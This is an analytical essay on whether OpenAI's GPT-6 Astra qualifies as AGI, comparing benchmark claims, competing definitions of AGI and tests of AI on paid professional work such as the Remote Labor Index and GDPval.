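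OpenAI's launch post compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison on that harness is 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI estimated that Sol would get about 30% with the adapter, according to a note on its scorecard that the forum user intenex quoted. Astra is far ahead either way. The mismatched pair still circulated widely. The Next Web admits to having printed it without the caveat, and Fortune added a clarification the day after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) gave both results in its headline on the first day.

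OpenAI's embargoed draft gave the score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the run at high effort. The launch post reports the best score at any setting, so this change has an innocent explanation. The reasons for other changes are less clear. The Next Web reports that Forlini compared saved copies of the post and found five altered figures. One was Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers with invented content, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact version and set-up.

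ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change". It said it had expected people to remain more efficient, but Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

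A result from August supports that warning. Franzen reports that Nvidia announced a harness that solved every level of the test's public games, and The Next Web identifies the model inside it as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% on its own. The public games are a weaker test than the restricted set on which ARC Prize scored Astra, but if a perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia would have had a strong claim to it a month before Astra.

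### Tests of work and older tests of intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, and the launch post's figures relevant to that definition are more modest. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional tasks, a big improvement on Sol's 18.1%. On Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, Astra scored 59.3%, a small improvement on Sol's 53.6%.

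Neither score can show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. Testing whether it can "outperform humans" requires a human score, and OpenAI's table compares Astra only with other models. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is superhuman if skilled employees would get 30%, but far below their level if they would get 95%. Even if Astra beat people, the tasks might not represent most of the economy, however that is measured. The scores do show that Astra will fail at such tasks often enough that customers will need to check its work, which is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous".

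Independent results were mixed too. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Astra improved on long pieces of knowledge work but fell by about as much on a benchmark that weights tasks by economic value. These results count against the suggestion that historians may pick out Astra as the first AGI, because Fable 5.1 has at least as good a claim based on general ability and Astra got worse on one measure of economic value.

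The AGI Society instead collected tests that researchers had proposed before anybody had a model to promote. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Others require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, or a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. More recent tests include ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose for a bet.

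The comparison mainly reveals gaps in the testing of Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models, and the report states that several other proposed dimensions of intelligence had not been tested on Astra at all. It concludes that no generally accepted test exists, so neither Brockman nor his critics could cite a result from one. A long list of old proposals can also set the standard too high, because a system that cannot find a coffee cup might still do most office work.

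Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and that he was confident it would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He may well be right, but the charter doesn't require all human abilities, and few employers pay for work that an eight-year-old could do. His other point is harder to answer. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence, and Walsh suspects that no single test can show that a system is "general".

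Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions of AGI. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter" is hard to turn into something measurable. She therefore does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI. But if AGI has no stable definition, as her argument suggests, the claim that Astra isn't AGI is as unsupported as the claim that it is.

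### A stronger model and a limited release

Within days of these statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations that describe fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society points out that an ability shown by several systems together is not necessarily an ability of Astra.

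A product launch is therefore the wrong event to use for dating AGI by capability. If the internal model is AGI, it became AGI before OpenAI told anyone, and 3 September has no special significance. If it isn't, the weaker Astra presumably isn't either, unless Astra has some breadth that the internal model lacks. A great proof would not settle the question, because mathematics is only one field.

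Brockman's claim could apply to the stronger model. Fried reports that he believed *OpenAI* had reached AGI, which could be true even if the only model that qualified was unreleased. That version of the claim is easier to defend but much harder to check. Outsiders can test Astra and dispute the result, but with an unreleased model they must rely on what its makers publish.

Not all customers could use Astra on launch day either. OpenAI first gave it to some organisations in Daybreak, its restricted-access programme, and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days". Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted the launch that day but had not yet tried the model. The released version also refused advanced cybersecurity tasks, although OpenAI had tested its full abilities in that field with the safeguards off. "Astra" therefore referred both to a model OpenAI had tested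 and to a product that would do less.

Astra could not have met a deployment definition of AGI that Thursday. The nearest thing to evidence of real use was internal deployment, or use within the company that built the model. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was already changing how people worked at OpenAI, where staff had used it to find and repair weaknesses in the company's own systems. This was useful work for a real employer, but only one, and the model's builders were on hand. Fried wrote that it "remains to be seen" how well Astra would handle such tasks elsewhere without critical errors.

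### Why companies use the term

Siegler explains the episode by saying that AGI has become a marketing term, so OpenAI may as well use it to market its models. Astra's pricing gives this some support. Its list price was two and a half times Sol's, according to The Next Web, even though the two models had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index. That gave OpenAI good reason to talk about a new era. But "marketing" covers several motives, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

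The mission is the best documented, since Brockman gave it as his own answer. OpenAI has organised itself around a mission that names AGI. It had a head of mission alignment, who described the job in a talk for OpenAI's forum as finding the ways the technology serves the mission. The word would therefore be hard for OpenAI to drop, even though its chief executive thinks it is poorly defined. Brockman also used AGI as the name of a product plan when he told Stratechery that OpenAI wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for home and work.

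Investment provides a second motive. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* reports that by the spring of 2026 OpenAI had abandoned video generation and was concentrating on text models. Brockman defended the bet by saying that the question of how far such models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI". A promise of AGI can justify spending that sales of the current model would not. The chip supplier has a more obvious interest, because talk of AGI helps to sell processors, and Huang mentioned the processors in the announcement itself.

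The evidence about recruitment is indirect. Two decades earlier, Goertzel wanted the name "AGI" to attract collaborators, and it evidently can. Brockman told Stratechery that he left the payments company Stripe because helping AI to go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. People who share that view are likely to prefer a laboratory that is building AGI to one that is improving spreadsheet software. None of this shows that Brockman was thinking about hiring at the briefing.

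A planned share sale is the weakest of the proposed explanations. Neither Fried nor Forlini connects Brockman's remarks with one. A sale would also create mixed incentives, because a company about to sell shares wants to appear ahead but has to be careful about factual claims that buyers could later hold against it. A personal opinion about a "spiritual concept" would satisfy both needs, which makes the explanation appealing but doesn't show that a sale motivated the remarks.

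People with an interest in claiming AGI may still be right, and the sceptics have interests too. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, and would have less to do if the gap closed. But someone with a motive to say "AGI" could say so whether or not it had arrived, so the scores are better evidence than the word alone.

### In defence of an "AGI era"

Bauschard offers the best defence of Brockman, which is to read "Welcome to the AGI era" as a claim about history. On this reading, it means that a change has started whose importance will be obvious later, not that OpenAI tested Astra for AGI and it passed. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones, and the internet era began long before the internet had billions of users. People recognised the smartphone and internet eras afterwards.

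The smartphone era began with an actual smartphone, if a poor one. The comparison therefore holds only if Astra or something like it is already a primitive AGI, which is the point in dispute. Bauschard stops short of calling Astra AGI and settles on "proto-AGI", because the public evidence does not show human-level ability across real life or superiority at most economically valuable work.

Still, the term AGI can mark a real change even without an exact threshold, so people who apply it to Astra are not necessarily marketing the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and Astra scored 62.7% in September without the adapter. StudioMeyer argues that most debates about AGI had in mind something that answers questions, like a reference book, and that a model which opens a design program, moves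 the parts and saves the file is a different sort of thing.

Siegler doubts that AGI will have a single moment of arrival, and finds it odd that Brockman and Altman were already describing the launch in hindsight on the day it happened. Brockman partly concedes the first point when he says that AGI came in bits and pieces. His prediction can at least be checked in a couple of years, whereas claims about an "era" usually cannot. If people in 2028 do date AGI to September 2026, they may well choose the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes announcement instead of GPT-6 Astra.

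## Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" and the case for leaving deployment out

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have argued since 2023 that AGI does not depend on customers using it, so an unreleased model could qualify. *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), examined nine existing definitions, drew six principles from them and proposed a scale for rating AI systems. The fourth principle is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Shane Legg, one of the co-authors, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel two decades earlier.

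### Performance, breadth and autonomy

The scale measures performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Above the lowest level, Morris and colleagues compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a translation program must match the median person who can translate between the two languages. Matching the median adult would be trivial, since most adults couldn't translate a sentence.

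| Level | Standard | Narrow systems at this level | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
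| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. They put the threshold in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional", reading "outperform humans" as beating nearly all skilled workers.

The cognitive tasks include learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. They exclude physical work, so a Competent AGI might be unable to mend a roof or lift a patient. Morris and colleagues think a robot body would make a system more general, but they don't require one for AGI.

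The ratings of general systems date from September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. Three years later AI was solving famous mathematical problems, so the ratings are now only of historical interest.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to a fully autonomous agent. In between, people use AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert that leads the work. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users decide which level to use. For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner may want to practise in one that can't. Under this scheme, a system could be AGI even if its owners made it wait for a person's approval before every step. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes high autonomy part of its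 definition of AGI.

### Why potential might be enough

Morris and colleagues hold that a system is AGI once someone has demonstrated that it can do the required tasks at the required level. They leave deployment out of the definition mainly because it faces "non-technical hurdles", such as laws, social attitudes, and ethical and safety concerns.

"Levels of AGI" criticises OpenAI's charter partly because defining AGI by economic value seems to imply that somebody must deploy a system to realise that value. Yet a system might be able to do valuable work that the law or public opinion keeps it from doing. The paper also questions whether economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price.

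The argument for leaving deployment out is strongest when the same system is subject to different rules in different places. Suppose one country bans an AI system from giving medical advice and a neighbouring country allows it. If a system had to be deployed to count as AGI, this one might be AGI in only one of the two countries, and a legislature could remove that status by banning its use. People don't judge human ability this way. A surgeon who moves abroad still knows how to operate while waiting a year for a licence.

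A deployment condition would also create a safety problem, because a laboratory that could identify AGI only by releasing it would have to take the risk before knowing how large it was. Morris and colleagues want dangerous abilities to be tested in sandboxes, closed environments where a system can't affect the outside world. Under a definition based on sales, a company could also avoid the AGI label, and any duties attached to it, by keeping its best system for itself.

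The principle works better for legal obstacles than for safety concerns. A hospital's refusal to use a system because the law forbids it is not evidence of what the system can do, but if the hospital rejects the system because it makes up a dosage once a month, that is evidence that it can't do the job. Morris and colleagues list safety among the non-technical hurdles, but they also expect a general system to be reliably correct, so by their own criteria some failures to deploy do count against a system.

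*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) points out that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions. A supporter of the DeepMind principle can accept this and still treat whether AGI exists as a separate question from whether it has spread.

### DeepMind's later work and the choice of humans

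DeepMind's 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" did not include a test for AGI. Morris and colleagues proposed no set of tasks and declined to specify what percentage of tasks would count as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably not 100%.

DeepMind published a plan for such a test in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give a system private tasks that it could not have seen in training, then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, and plot where the system falls among them on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, but one that fell below the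 median on any of them would probably struggle with some real situations.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and do not score a real one. They also find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system, with its built-in tools, instead of trying to isolate the model. By that standard, Astra's score with OpenAI's adapter is a better measure than its score on the standard harness. They admit it is odd that tools can make a system count as more intelligent, since nobody thinks a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

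The comparison group has changed since 2023. Morris and colleagues used adults with the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), another DeepMind report, uses "AGI" to mean "Competent AGI" but describes that level as "median human-level" ability, without specifying that the humans have the relevant skill.

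For specialised work, there is a large gap between the median adult and the median skilled adult. Suppose that 20 adults in every 1,000 can interpret a chest X-ray. A system could beat the median adult by doing better than someone who is guessing, but to match the median skilled adult it would have to do as well as the middle of those 20. Comparing a system with all adults makes more sense for Burnell and colleagues, who want to test basic faculties that everyone has, such as attention. It is harder to justify in a general definition of AGI, because people who want an X-ray interpreted ask someone who has that skill.

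DeepMind's researchers did not think AI had met even the looser standard. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". Their report cites AI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, but that proof shows ability only in mathematics.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went further than DeepMind and scored real models. *A Definition of AGI* starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which abilities tend to go together in human test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the team dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, from the theory's list of broad abilities and arrived at ten domains.

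Each domain is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. They add up the points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
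| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Because the total is a sum, a system with no lasting memory but full marks everywhere else would get 90% and seem close to AGI, even though an employee with the same profile would have to relearn the job every day.

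The total also depends on the equal weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or 52%. If it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would have 57 out of 90, or 63%. The weights don't change what counts as AGI, because that requires full marks in every area, but they do change how far away AGI seems.

Both models are now old, and we can't infer Astra's score from the table. In the essay *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026), Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with software that lets it work as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks. Researchers still use the old figures, as in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026), which takes its scores from the 2025 table.

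### Scholars who think AGI is already here

Leaving out deployment makes it possible to argue that AGI arrived long before it changed the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made this argument in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote it with Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist who had once been Google's director of research.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig first contrast narrow systems with general ones. A narrow system does a set of tasks that its engineers chose in advance, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections. The language models of 2023 could do tasks that nobody had trained them for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found them general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of data they handled, the languages they used, and their ability to learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. This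 last ability matters most to their argument because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training to almost any task a user can describe.

The models also made things up and got simple sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would produce superintelligence, which is a different goal. They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by today's standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They attribute the reluctance to recognise AGI partly to reasonable doubts about tests, and otherwise to loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences.

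Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected the claim within about a week. Morris and colleagues were more measured, agreeing that generality is essential but also requiring performance. A model that can attempt any sum but often gets it wrong is general only in a weak sense. The comparison with ENIAC doesn't address these errors, since a slow computer still reaches the right answer. The dispute is partly about labels, because Morris and colleagues called the same models "Emerging AGI", which could be misread as agreement with the claim.

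Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, had much better models to point to. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, and published their comment in the journal Nature in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, their argument runs roughly as follows:

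1. General intelligence means competence across many domains, with strong performance within them. Individual humans have it.
2. It therefore can't require anything that individual humans lack, such as perfect knowledge or mastery of every task. Nor does it require a human-like brain or superhuman ability.
3. People infer intelligence in one another from what they do and say, and should judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
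4. That evidence comes in three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and the third is revolutionary discovery.
5. Language models have reached the first two tiers. Few humans reach the third, so general intelligence can't require it.

For the first tier, Johnson cites a test in which judges mistook GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

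Chen and colleagues treat most objections as double standards. They answer the objection that models make false statements by pointing out that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They regard profitability as a possible result of general intelligence rather than part of it. They also compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to give accurate answers, in a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

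On the same site, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Knowledge of how a system works is therefore relevant, and ignoring it, even to avoid bias, would be bad reasoning. This is a good objection to a claim about intelligence, but it has less force against Morris and colleagues, who define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Testing with new tasks also reduces the problem in practice, because nobody can have stored the answers in advance.

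Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias towards humans. He argues that if human abilities set the standard, they can't exclude an ability merely because it is human. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

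Todd examined several capability definitions at about the same time and concluded that AGI had not arrived. He and Chen's group agree on much of what models can do, and differ largely over which humans to compare them with. Chen and colleagues compare them with a single person, who can't do most jobs either. Todd would compare them with specialists, because employers don't fill jobs with people chosen at random. He also lists things that models did worse than almost anyone, such as organising a contractor over several days or learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of that list may already be out of date, but such weaknesses are harder for Chen and colleagues to dismiss than the lack of a Nobel Prize, because they concern ordinary abilities that individual humans have.

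### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by holding fixed the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

The claim passed only under a performance definition, which a system meets by beating people at some set of tasks. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, and definitions based on learning new skills efficiently. The result was indeterminate under an economic definition, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, because there was no evidence about AI substituting for workers. Aguilera Briones also included the position that AGI has no usable definition, under which the claim can't be judged.

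The claim met the definition that Aguilera Briones considered least fit for settling public disputes. That definition doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or whether the system must act on its own, and the person making the claim can choose tasks that suit the system.

These results deserve limited weight. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that other people still need to apply the method independently. The performance definition is a reconstruction of a popular view, so some of its vagueness comes from the reconstruction. The wording of the claim also largely determined the outcome, because beating people at "many" tasks doesn't imply beating them at most tasks, let alone getting full marks in ten domains. A claim that Astra matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks would have been a harder case.

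The economic result is more useful than the high score on cognitive tests, which left the question open. Cognitive tests are the wrong kind of evidence for a claim about work, so a higher score would not settle it either.

### Can a trial stand in for real use?

A serious objection to the DeepMind principle is that even if AGI doesn't require deployment by definition, nobody can establish broad ability without it. Exam questions usually have known answers and contain all the information needed to reach them. An accountant, however, may have to work with a client who sends half the receipts, changes their mind and forgets what they agreed to months earlier.

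Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that the models of 2023, which could pass law and medical exams, were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors. When a person passes such an exam, we can reasonably assume that they can also do many related things it doesn't test. But a model may have been trained specifically to answer the exam's types of question, and then the assumption fails. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how their ten faculties relate to practical work. They don't regard cognitive tests as a substitute for trying a system on the actual tasks it will do.

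Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough instructions. They concluded that tests should approximate how systems perform when deployed, not under ideal conditions.

That conclusion also suggests that the best reply to the objection is to recreate working conditions in the test. Testers could give a system a real client's incomplete records, hire someone to play the client and change the instructions halfway through, and ask accountants to mark the results without knowing who produced them. Human accountants would do the same job for comparison. A ban on AI accountancy need not prevent this, because no client would rely on the accounts. Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding new tasks, which makes it harder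 for developers to train for the test. Researchers have already built tests from real freelance projects.

Controlled trials of this sort can answer much of the objection, but are poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a system makes a ruinous mistake in one job out of 1,000. A trial of 100 jobs has about a 90% chance of finding no such mistake (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, testers would need about 3,000 jobs, each checked by an expert. A firm with many clients might do that many in a few months. Some work also takes a year because other people take that long to respond, and a trial can't easily shorten it.

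Deployment is also imperfect evidence of what a system can do. Customers tend to give a new system the easy jobs, and their staff may correct its mistakes before anyone counts them. A year of satisfied customers may show only that the system can do the work with human supervision. A controlled trial can test the system without supervision on randomly chosen jobs.

Trials and real use therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. A capability definition can draw on both, but it cannot treat real use as part of what AGI is.

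## The Remote Labor Index and other tests on paid work

Some researchers test AI on work that people have already paid a professional to do. Such tests are more like employment than exams are, but nobody depends on the work the AI produces. Two of the best known appeared in the autumn of 2025 and gave very different impressions. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on nearly half of the tasks.

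### Projects that someone had already bought

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 after several rounds of checks. The projects include work in architecture, product design, animation, audio production, video games and data analysis.

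Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the mean to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three judges then independently compare it with the professional's version and give it one of three scores:

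1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

The majority decides. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the agent gets a 2 or a 3, so an agent that succeeds on six of the 240 projects has a rate of 2.5%.

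Judges, rather than actual clients, compare the agent's work with a professional's and imagine how a reasonable client would view it. The automation rate could understate how much work clients would give to AI, because a real client might gladly pay $5 for a logo slightly worse than the professional's $200 version. It could also overstate that amount, because the judges spend an average of 11 minutes on each comparison and may miss faults that a client would discover later.

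Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but judges who reject almost everything will usually agree. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent at launch was Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, about half its score by number of projects. The choice of unit, which OpenAI's charter leaves open, affects the result here too.

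Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

These results are out of date. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because American export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). All three models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best agents can probably do better now.

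Part of the increase came from better working conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, whereas the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the sixfold rise reflects changes in both the models and their working conditions.

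Fable 5 still failed more than five projects out of six. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished work.

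### GDPval and its blind comparisons

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. The researchers chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of digital tasks, including editors, compliance officers and social workers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task might require a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal document.

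For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the work of models and professionals without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, far longer than on the Remote Labor Index.

At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI had an interest in a test that made AI look useful, but it ranked a competitor's model first. By April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its own GPT-5.5.

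Because ties count as successes, a model equal to professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If they tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40%, and the model would score 60%. But ties can't easily explain GPT-5.5's score, which would be consistent with equality only if nearly 70% of the comparisons were ties.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks, 220 in the set that experts grade |
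| Median time for a professional | 11.5 hours | 5 hours in the graded set |
| Question for the judge | Would a reasonable client accept it? | Which version is better? |
| Judge knows which version is the professional's | Yes | No |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

### Why one model can score 6% and 85%

The freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks, but length does not seem to be the main reason GPT-5.5's two scores differ. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours, and worse as the tasks grew longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where success stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased. If length were the main cause, GPT-5.5 should have done well on the short freelance projects. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but current models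 can't, while a model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

Missing context doesn't explain much of the gap either, because the freelance projects also come with a full brief and all the necessary files. Both tests leave out the stage in which a worker finds out what the client needs. Missing context does make work harder. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was wanted.

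Testing for preference rather than acceptance can raise or lower a model's score. A model can win on GDPval with work that nobody should use if the professional's version is worse, and it can lose with usable work. When experts looked again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Some of that work might have passed on the Remote Labor Index. Judges who know which version came from a professional may be harder on the other one, but this is unlikely to explain most of a gap of nearly 80 points.

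The type of work is a better explanation. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which AI models produce well. The freelance projects include far more animation, 3D design and architecture. An agent has to watch an animation or rotate a 3D model to find its errors, and Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and fix such work.

Whole projects can also fail in more ways. The median GDPval task in the graded set requires one file, and a submission with a weak paragraph may still win. An architectural project may require a floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the same room. If the window moves between the plan and the picture, the client can't use the set, even if each piece is good on its own. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the type of work from the effect of having to deliver a whole project. Researchers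 could do so by grading the parts of each freelance project separately, under GDPval's rules.

The charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", and the two scores cover different parts of that work. An 85% score on office documents and a 6% score on design projects can't be averaged into a share of the whole unless we know how much of each the economy contains.

### Twenty steps at 95%

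Errors can also accumulate within a job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent does each one correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the job, the agent's chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it would be 82%. To complete 95% of jobs, the agent would need to get 99.74% of steps right, or make about one error in every 390 steps.

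If a checker catches four out of five errors and the agent then fixes them, 1% of steps end in an uncorrected error. The chance of completing the job rises from 36% to 82%, even though the agent is no better at its first attempt.

Roughly speaking, the newer agents on the Remote Labor Index use a critic agent that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The worker agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the spending limit is reached. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, because worker agents tend to overrate their own output.

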